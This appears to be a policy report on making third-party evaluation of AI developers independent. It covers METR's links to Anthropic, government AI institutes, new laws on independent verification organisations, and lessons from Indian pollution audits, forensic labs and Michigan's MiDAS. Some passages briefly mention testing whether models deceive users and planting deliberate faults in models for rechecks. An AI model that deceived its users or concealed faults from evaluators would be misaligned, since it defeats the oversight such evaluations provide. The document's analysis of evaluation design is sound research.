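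Gyges also traces links through METR's funders. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, once supported the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof. The rule on METR's About page against donations from AI companies' employees does not mention investors.

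The other two criticisms concern METR's size and authority. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR can also stay only as long as Anthropic wants it to, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Both criticisms are hard to dispute, because half a person-year is very little time to understand a company of that size, and a promise of "ongoing" access is not a legal duty.

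METR responds to the first criticism mainly with disclosure. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a finding, but it does not make the evaluator more objective. In Daniel Murrie's experiment, fifteen minutes with a lawyer could shift experts' scores. Years of friendship could plausibly have a larger effect, though nobody has tested this with AI evaluators.

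METR's record is a better defence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

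METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms. But in both reviews METR accepted the conclusion that mattered most to the company, that the risk was low. METR may have been right. Reviews of real models cannot show whether it was, because nobody knows the correct answer, which is why blind proficiency tests would be so useful.

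Gyges's comparison with financial auditors is also hard to apply in practice. So few people are qualified that a rule excluding anyone with social ties to a developer would leave few experienced evaluators. Accenture's staff may have fewer friends at Anthropic than METR's do, but Accenture has much larger commercial ties to the company, so choosing between them means choosing which conflict of interest to accept. Using both could help if neither relies on the other's findings.

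### Government evaluators

Government evaluators do not depend on AI developers for funding or contracts. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is publicly funded and answers to ministers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce.

The British and American institutes have depended on developers for access to models, however. Britain set up its institute in 2023 without giving it legal power to demand access. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test their major models before and after release, but those agreements were voluntary too. An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending a developer, because it could lose access to the next model. The European AI Office has stronger legal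 powers, since the EU's AI Act allows it to demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself.

Governments also have interests of their own. The Department of Commerce exists to promote American business. When it renamed its AI institute in 2025, it told the institute to defend American technology companies against burdensome foreign regulation, as well as test their models. Britain signed an agreement with Anthropic that year to explore using its AI in public services, so the government that runs the UK institute may also deploy the company's AI. The 2009 committee refused to put its proposed forensic institute in the Department of Justice because that department prosecutes people. The same reasoning would count against putting an AI evaluator in a department that wants AI companies to succeed, though the committee never considered the question.

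Government and private evaluators are not entirely separate either. The AI Security Institute funds METR and works with it, and METR belongs to a consortium that NIST organised. These links spread scarce expertise, but they could also lead government and private evaluators to share the same blind spots. If a government institute and METR both judged a model safe using similar methods, the second judgement would add less assurance than it appeared to.

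## Who should choose, pay and license AI evaluators?

Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws on independent AI evaluation in 2026, and all three let a company choose and pay its own evaluator. The best evidence against this arrangement comes from a trial with pollution auditors in India. The auditors reported far more truthfully when researchers assigned them to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings.

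### What the laws require

Illinois's AI safety law goes further than earlier laws in California and New York by making large developers retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues note that auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law names no body to license them. The independence requirement probably bars auditors from owning shares in the developer, but it is hard to see how an auditor can be fully independent of a company that hires it, since it may want the contract again next year.

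California's SB 813, signed by the governor on September 9, 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether an IVO is free of the company's operational and management control. No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

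A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register from 2029. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version also barred them from working for a company within 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature dropped both bans. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with a developer as soon as the audit ends, unless the law's general rule against conflicts of interest prevented it.

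As introduced in July 2026, the federal FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. The SAFE AI Act, another federal proposal, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. Neither was law in early December, when Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that FRONTIER's sponsor had revised the bill and that SAFE AI was still a discussion draft.

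The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Each developer searches for and chooses its own evaluators, and can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches properly and finds nobody suitable.

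| Law or bill | Stage in December 2026 | Who chooses the evaluator | Main safeguard for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Developer | "Financially independent" auditor |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Any company that wants an assessment | No payment by results |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registration starts in 2029 | Not specified | No job-hunting with the company during an audit |
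| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | Company, from up to five approved IVOs | State approval of each IVO |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developer | Evaluator from outside the company |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, since revised | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Federal licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government | Evaluators who work for the government |

### What a renewal is worth

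California's rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next year. The example below uses invented numbers to show why that matters.

Suppose there are five evaluators and five developers, and each developer needs one evaluation a year, for a fee of $1 million. A developer renews its evaluator's contract 90 percent of the time after a favourable report and 30 percent of the time after an unfavourable one. An evaluator that loses its contract finds no other work the next year. Over two years, an evaluator can expect to earn $1.9 million if its first report is favourable (1 + 0.9 × 1) and $1.3 million if it is unfavourable (1 + 0.3 × 1). An unfavourable first report therefore reduces its expected income by $600,000, even though the fee for each evaluation doesn't depend on the result.

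Suppose a fund shuffles the five evaluators among the five developers every year. Each evaluator will have work next year whatever it reports. But if the developer can still negotiate the fee, it might reward a favorable report by paying the evaluator $200,000 for "additional work." Fixing the fee and banning side payments prevents this.

| Arrangement | Expected income after a favourable report | Expected income after an unfavourable report | Reward for leniency |
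|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer decides on renewal | $1.9 million | $1.3 million | $600,000 |
| Random assignment, negotiable fee | $2.2 million | $2.0 million | $200,000 |
| Random assignment, fixed fee | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $0 |

Even the last arrangement rewards an evaluator for doing too little. If a thorough evaluation costs the evaluator $800,000 and a superficial one $300,000, cutting corners raises its profit from $200,000 to $700,000. Suppose the fund rechecks one evaluation in five, always recognises superficial work, and withdraws the evaluator's licence when it finds any. Cutting corners then earns an extra $500,000 at a 20 percent risk of losing the licence, so doing the work properly is more profitable only if the licence is worth more than $2.5 million, or over 12 years of profits from thorough work. The fund would need to recheck more often, impose fines or pay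 more for accurate work.

There is some evidence that repeat business matters in practice. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

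### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and by 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the results were unreliable. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants in the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system worked like this:

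1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover real measurements. Plants in the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges took their own readings for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
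4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these rechecks earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants in the old system. The auditors had reported only 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent were. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously close to the limit, as if the auditors had wanted to pass plants without attracting attention. The table compares the two systems. The new system's figures in the last two rows are calculated from the reported effects.

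| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

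About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports, because several plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

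In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that makes the assignments, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence them. J-PAL, a research network that includes Duflo and colleagues, does not report whether the statewide system has worked as well as the trial.

This is the most direct test available of separating the evaluator from the party that pays it, but the researchers changed several things at once and could not measure the effect of each. They think the changes depend on one another. For example, if nobody rechecked their work, auditors might keep a higher fee without doing better audits. Reported pollution also rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although this was not part of the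 randomized comparison.

An AI version would be harder to run. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but evaluators have no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model would deceive its users. Rechecks would have to rely on models with deliberately inserted faults or on a second evaluator's judgement. The trial also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers and not many more qualified evaluators.

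### Would a licence be enough?

Most American proposals are based on the idea that private evaluators can keep up with AI better than a government agency can. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces this idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, who calls it "private governance". The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check for them. Supporters expect competition among IVOs to improve their standards.

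Competition pushes suppliers to improve whatever their customers care about. A developer choosing from a list of licensed IVOs might pick the cheapest, as English police forces did with accredited laboratories, or the one least likely to delay a release.

Gujarat licensed auditors under strict formal rules before the experiment. Each audit team needed certain scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, far less than the measurements in it should have cost. The regulator distrusted the audits so much that it barely reviewed them. This is strong evidence that a licence does little good if the client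 still chooses the auditor and nobody checks the work.

Kalkar and colleagues want a licensing body to check a random selection of finished evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that prompt credible complaints. An IVO would have to redo unsupported work at its own expense, and could lose its licence after serious or repeated failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards would need government approval. But if a state has only five IVOs, the most that Connecticut's pilot allows, withdrawing one licence could leave some companies with nobody qualified to assess them. England's forensic regulator faces the same problem with Eurofins.

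Developers could also gain influence over the licensing body. SB 813 requires California's agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, and including rivals makes it harder for one company to write the rules in its own favor. But the companies share an interest in cheap, predictable assessments, and they can afford to send people to every meeting.

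This influence would matter more if a certificate gave a developer more legal protection. An early version of SB 813 would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law dropped this presumption, which makes a lenient certificate less valuable. The federal discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except those over wilful misconduct. That might encourage evaluators to publish bad news, but it would also protect careless ones.

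A licensing body costs money even if it does no testing. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the auditor register. Even the lower figure is about seven times the budget of the Texas Forensic Science Commission. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told California legislators that audits were costly and the auditing industry was still developing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This is a fair objection to making every small company buy an audit, but a weaker one for the largest developers, as Anthropic's planned spending with Accenture shows.

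### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose the system for AI evaluation closest to Gujarat's. A law would require companies to pay into a fund, with higher fees for those that needed more evaluation. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. An independent committee would reject inadequate plans and compare prices only among the rest. The fund would pay the winning IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, regardless of its findings. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement.

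The plan borrows from two American precedents. Public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. Neither removes the industry's influence entirely. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the companies that pay them. A permanent fee would better protect an AI fund from this kind of influence.

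The biggest difference from Gujarat is that a committee would choose the evaluator. The committee could assign an evaluator who understands biology to a model with biological risks, which a lottery might not do. But committee members have friends and answer to politicians, and evaluators who want more work might try to please the committee instead of the developers. As a reasonable compromise, the committee could decide which evaluators are qualified for a job and then draw lots among them. Even if only two were qualified, the draw would keep the developer from choosing between them.

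The forensic record suggests two further precautions. A fund should not earn more when evaluators find more faults, for example by keeping the fines, because that would work like a conviction fee. The fund also needs protection from the people who set its budget, a protection that even Houston's independent laboratory lacks. Giving the fund its own fees, set by law, would make it more secure, although a legislature under pressure from the industry could still change the law.

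A fund cannot create expertise quickly. Gujarat's regulator received more applications from auditors than it needed, partly because the new fees were higher. Higher fees might also attract people to AI evaluation, but many people with the right skills already work for developers. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and on grants for new evaluators, which should help eventually but not in the first few years.

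### Letting insurers decide

The Institute for Law & AI would make developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring IVOs. An insurer that missed a serious danger would have to pay for some of the damage, whereas an IVO might lose only its fee and its reputation. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to look hard for problems and to charge careless developers more. In a separate essay, the Institute compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood benefits from every fire prevented.

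Insurers may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still have no good way to verify their customers' security. Insurers would therefore need AI evaluators too, though they would have more reason than a developer to choose strict ones.

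Insurance also works badly for the largest risks, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against AI disasters. Developers of models that used more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay according to the risk they posed. The government would then have a reason to assess that risk accurately, but developers would press it to keep the price low. Trout concedes that the financial argument fails for risks to human survival, since no government could pay for those either.

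Crime laboratories provide little evidence about this design. Compensation for wrongful convictions gives governments some reason to want accurate results, but it comes years too late, as it did for Glen Dale Woodall. An insurance premium would at least make a developer pay for risky behaviour before anything went wrong.

### Government testing

Most American crime laboratories are government bodies, and public ownership did not prevent their failures. Government AI evaluators may also share their government's interest in promoting the industry or getting a new model to its army. Placing evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, gives them better access but does not make the government neutral.

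Ministers might press a government tester to hurry a national champion's model to market, or to punish a company that had criticised them. An advisory body is especially easy to silence, as the end of the National Commission on Forensic Science showed. Fixed terms for the tester's leaders and a separate budget would help, but Washington's crime laboratory shows that a separate agency can still be too close to a mayor.

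Governments also struggle to hire. Kalkar and colleagues warn that limits on public salaries could weaken even a body that only licenses evaluators, and the problem would be worse for one that did the testing. The EU's AI Act offers a partial solution by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A public body can then choose the evaluator without employing every specialist it might need. This would work well with a common fund, because the developer would neither choose the experts nor pay them directly.

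### Getting a second laboratory to repeat the work

Under any of these designs, a mistake can go unnoticed if only one evaluator examines the model. Roger Koppl, the economist who co-wrote the paper on conviction fees, thinks monopoly is a central problem in forensic science. In *CSI for Real* (2007), he proposed that each jurisdiction use several competing laboratories and divide the evidence among them at random. Some evidence would also go to a second laboratory, without the first knowing which cases were being checked. If a laboratory slanted its results, a rival might then expose it.

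Repeating even a small share of the work could catch an analyst who often falsifies results. If a second laboratory repeats 10 percent of cases at random, an analyst who falsifies one result will probably get away with it. If an analyst falsifies 20, the chance that the second laboratory repeats at least one of those cases is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Zain and Yvonne Woods would have been unlikely to last for years under such a system. It would have been less effective against the errors of the FBI's hair examiners, because nearly all of them made the same mistake.

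The forensic scandals support Koppl's idea of making second opinions routine better than they support moving laboratories to a new agency. Later tests by someone else cleared Woodall, Jeffrey Pierce and Josiah Sutton, and experts hired by prosecutors found the errors in Washington. Those second opinions depended on luck, persistence or money.

For AI, his proposal would give two evaluators the same question, model version and access, and keep each from seeing the other's conclusions until both had finished. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators do not do this, because the evaluators are mostly studying different things. Repeating all of a study as long as METR's at Anthropic would also take up scarce experts' time. A second evaluator could instead repeat the parts that depend most on judgement, such as grading a sample of transcripts, or rerun the one test the conclusion depends on. Kalkar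 and colleagues would reserve part of their proposed fund for replications, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

Random repeats would deter AI evaluators less than crime laboratories, because evaluators produce few reports. If the fund repeated one in five evaluations, an evaluator that slanted all five of its reports in a year would have a 67 percent chance of facing at least one repeat (1 − 0.8⁵). Developers would also worry about showing their secrets to twice as many outsiders. And if the two evaluators disagreed, nobody would know straight away which was right. The fund could pay for a third opinion, but where the evidence is ambiguous, it might be more honest to report both conclusions.

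## Who should be able to see and challenge the findings?

A defendant in an American criminal case can demand evidence that undermines a laboratory's report, question the analyst in court and arrange a new test. Nobody has comparable rights to challenge an AI evaluator's report. Defendants often can't make full use of their rights, because most cases end in guilty pleas and few defence lawyers can afford experts. Even so, defendants have used them to expose faults in DNA software that its owners had not reported.

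### What a defendant can demand

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. Later decisions extended this duty to evidence that only the police know about, so a negative test in a police laboratory's notes can count even if the prosecutor has never seen it. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. But prosecutors make this judgement first, and defence lawyers cannot object to the withholding of a test they don't know about. North Carolina's analysts, for example, left negative blood tests out of their reports for years.

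In the drug trial that led to *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the defendant had a right to question the analysts in person. Two years later it ruled that prosecutors could not substitute another analyst who had neither performed nor watched the test.

The certificates in *Melendez-Diaz* came from the Boston laboratory where Annie Dookhan worked. Her fraud continued for about two years after the decision, and the state police uncovered it, not a defence lawyer. A lawyer can ask a chemist how a test works and how often it fails, but is unlikely to discover from the answers that the chemist never ran the test.

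Retesting a sample can catch an analyst who lies, because it does not rely on the analyst's word. But there must be enough of the sample left, and somebody has to pay for the test. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, police who lose or destroy potentially useful evidence violate due process only if they act in bad faith. The court has required states to pay for a psychiatrist when a poor defendant's sanity is seriously in doubt, but lower courts disagree about how far that right extends to other experts.

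### Why few defendants use these rights

In 2012 the Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas produced 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. A defendant who pleads guilty never gets to question the analyst. Before a plea, prosecutors also have no constitutional duty to disclose evidence that only damages a witness's credibility, which might include an analyst's record of careless work.

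Some defendants plead guilty before there is any laboratory result to challenge. In 2014 and 2015, courts in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, cleared dozens of people who had pleaded guilty to drug offences. The laboratory had tested the evidence only after they pleaded, and found no illegal drugs.

Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, point out that defence lawyers are the only people in the system with a duty to look for flaws in the prosecution's evidence. Judges admit much imperfect evidence on the theory that jurors can discount it, and appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge. If the defence lawyer lacks the time or money to object, probably nobody will. Abebe and colleagues suggest that the constitutional right to an effective lawyer may require independent testing before a plea, but that right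 would do little for defendants without a budget for experts.

### What DNA mixture software computes

Probabilistic genotyping, which laboratories use when a sample may contain several people's DNA, is a subject for both forensic science and software auditing. The two leading programs in the United States are TrueAllele, first used in an American court in 2009, and STRmix. STRmix's developers say that by March 2025, 91 American laboratories were using it and it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

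In simplified form, an analysis has four steps:

1. The laboratory copies the DNA at about 20 locations, and a machine displays the variants it finds as peaks of different heights.
2. An analyst estimates how many people contributed to the sample.
3. The software considers combinations of genetic profiles that those people could have, and gives more weight to combinations that explain the peaks well.
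4. It compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, for example that the sample came from the suspect and two unknown people, or that it came from three unknown people.

The result is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed divided by the probability of the same data if the suspect did not. A ratio of 10,000 means that the data are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. It does not mean that the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed, because those odds also depend on how many other people could have left the DNA. If a million people could equally well have left it, the odds that it came from the suspect start at about 1 to a million, and the ratio raises them to about 1 to 100. If other evidence had already narrowed the possible sources to ten people, the same ratio would give odds of about 1,100 to 1.

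The analyst's estimate in step 2 can greatly change the result, and it is often wrong for complicated samples. In one New York City study, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The result can also depend on the program used. Abebe and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 case in which two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same DNA.

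### Who checks the software

The developer tests the program first. Each laboratory then has to do its own validation before using the program on real cases, partly to establish which kinds of sample it can handle. The defence can use the limits of this validation to challenge results. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated.

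Angela Jin and colleagues examined how well this works in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*. They compared five validation reports for STRmix with ASB 018, a standard for such studies that a forensic standards board published in 2020. The reports came from four laboratories and ran to more than 280 pages in all. All five could pass as compliant, although three predated the standard. None achieved everything the standard was meant to achieve.

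| Aim of the standard | What its wording requires | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|---|
| Test the analyst and the software together | Include an evaluation of user inputs | Two gave the software the true number of contributors |
| Judge results against criteria set in advance | "Address" accuracy | Used vague criteria such as "high" |
| Test enough samples | Perform "sufficient" studies | Did not discuss whether they had tested enough |
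| Set limits on use | No duty to state any limits | None used the software's failures to rule out a type of sample |
| Let outsiders check the work | Document and keep the results | Often left out details of the samples |

Maryland's state police laboratory found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16 percent of comparisons, and reported that it performed "as expected". The laboratory had not said beforehand what result would count as a failure, and a defence lawyer or prosecutor might have expected better. The defence also cannot hold a laboratory to a limit it never stated. Without a stated limit, the defendants in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* would have lacked their best argument.

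At least one laboratory may not have done its own checking. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation's report opens with a memo stating that the software's developer had submitted the summary and the data.

The study has limits. The researchers read the standard as permissively as they could, so an accrediting body might have failed some of these reports. They found only five public reports when there should be around 100. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software. But the standard's quoted wording is enough to support their main point, that a laboratory can "address" or "consider" a problem without measuring it.

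Compliance with such standards can persuade a judge. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted it in favour of admitting the software's results. California's new law could have a similar effect in lawsuits over AI, since it treats an audit that met the state's standards as relevant evidence. If it does, a vague standard would protect companies whose evaluators had done very little.

### Source code and trade secrets

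TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, treats its source code as a trade secret. It argues that competitors could copy the code, and that validation studies are a better way to judge the software's accuracy than reading about 170,000 lines of code. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court nevertheless ruled that a defendant's experts could examine the code under a protective order, which restricts who can see confidential material and how they can use it.

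New York City's experience supports that decision. Its medical examiner's office developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in more than 1,300 cases from 2011 to 2017. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the city to show the defence the source code. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert and later one of Jin's co-authors, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways users might not notice.

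Cybergenetics is right that source code is not enough. As Abebe and colleagues argue, an expert who reads the code without running it may find programming mistakes but learn little about how often the program is wrong. They propose "robust adversarial testing", in which the defence chooses both the samples and the measure of success.

If a defendant's brother had often visited the crime scene, the defence could run the software on mixtures that contained one brother's DNA but not the other's, and measure how often it wrongly included the missing brother. Relatives share many genetic variants, which makes such errors more likely, yet three of the five validations in Jin's study apparently did not set out to test mixtures of relatives.

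A tester who looks only for failures will find some in almost any software. In court, the prosecution can reply that the test samples were unlike the one in the case, and a judge or jury hears both arguments. Abebe and colleagues' proposal depends on that reply. It also depends on the defence having access to a working copy of the program and someone who knows how to test it, and they acknowledge that the legal system makes both hard to obtain.

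### Who could be the opponent of an AI evaluation?

A developer will contest a finding that its model is dangerous but has no reason to contest one that is too reassuring. Somebody else would have to challenge overly reassuring findings, and each obvious candidate lacks something that a well-funded defence lawyer has.

A regulator could have the legal power to demand evidence, but it would have to both argue one side of the case and decide it, and it may have few technical staff. Rival evaluators have the skills, and one could receive the first evaluator's evidence and a fee for making the best case that the conclusion is wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose a milder option, in which a panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work would review disputed findings. But the field is small, and an evaluator may hesitate to embarrass a colleague who could later review its work.

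Academic researchers gain more from publishing a surprising failure, but looking for one can break a developer's terms of use, and the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which many speakers wanted "safe harbors", meaning legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on the law of security research, said existing protections cover searches for security flaws but need to be extended explicitly to problems such as discrimination and harmful outputs. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom a researcher should tell about a flaw that affects every product built on a model.

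A safe harbor protects researchers who test a released product, but it does not give them access to a developer's training data or internal test results. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by letting researchers request an online platform's data if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The platform can propose alternative data. Kalkar and colleagues use these rules as a model for evaluators' requests to AI companies.

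Deployers and the people their systems affect have the most to lose from a false assurance. They also know things a developer does not, such as which patients a hospital treats or which claims an agency handles, but they often cannot see how the system works.

### The Michigan unemployment system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, an automated fraud detection system, in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' filings and federal databases, and sent multiple-choice questionnaires to anyone whose records did not match, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026).

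Over two years, MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement and demanded that they repay their benefits with penalties of 400 percent (Gilman, *Code and Consequences*, 2026). It did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. More than a thousand of the people it falsely accused declared bankruptcy. A later review of over 22,000 accusations found that 93 percent were wrong. *Barriers to Evidence* attributes this review to the state's Auditor General, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) attributes it to the agency.

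In 2020, Undark reported that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency still had not published details of the algorithm behind MiDAS, its automated system, almost seven years after the system started. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million class action settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

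Michigan's auditors struggled to get data from the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which depended on its supplier, FAST Enterprises. In its reply to the auditors, *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency also blamed "vendor dependence" and an ageing system for its slowness in making changes. The agency had an interest in blaming the supplier, but if what it said is true, it had accused thousands of people using a system it could not quickly explain or correct.

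The agency needed its supplier's help to answer the auditors who were examining it. A school or hospital that builds a service on another company's AI model could be in the same position. If ordered to open its records, it could produce only what the supplier had given it.

Courts can sometimes order disclosure of the missing evidence. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit over Medicaid benefits in Idaho, a court ordered the state to fully disclose a tool it used, including the training data, the weight of each variable, and the inputs and outputs for each person. The court also ordered a redesign and regular testing. By contrast, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that when Houston's teachers sued over a supplier's scoring algorithm in 2014, the school district defended keeping the algorithm secret by arguing that it was proprietary.

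*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over automated benefits systems and records how much evidence the challengers could see. Challengers had full access and won a remedy in Idaho, in Arkansas and in the Michigan class action. We can't conclude from these cases that access helped them win, because a court may be more willing to order disclosure when a case is already strong. In California, challengers got mass lockouts from benefits reversed without any access.

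Lawsuits also come after the damage. A deployer could instead insist on access before it buys a system. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* recommends that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, records of changes and incident reports. A large state can probably get such terms, but a single school has little bargaining power. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make developers share information with anyone officially evaluating a deployed system. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on them.

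### Showing different people different amounts

Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, under which each party sees as much of an evaluation as its role requires.

| Who | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Evaluated company and the body that licenses evaluators | The full report and records |
| Regulator or court | The full report and records, if the company has to correct something |
| People settling a dispute | The parts that concern the dispute |
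| Deployer | Findings about its own system, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results combined from many evaluations |
| Public | What the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations |

A public statement would be much better than a bare certificate. It would have to describe what the evaluator could not establish, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a developer could not secure a pass by withholding information. A developer that refused a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide.

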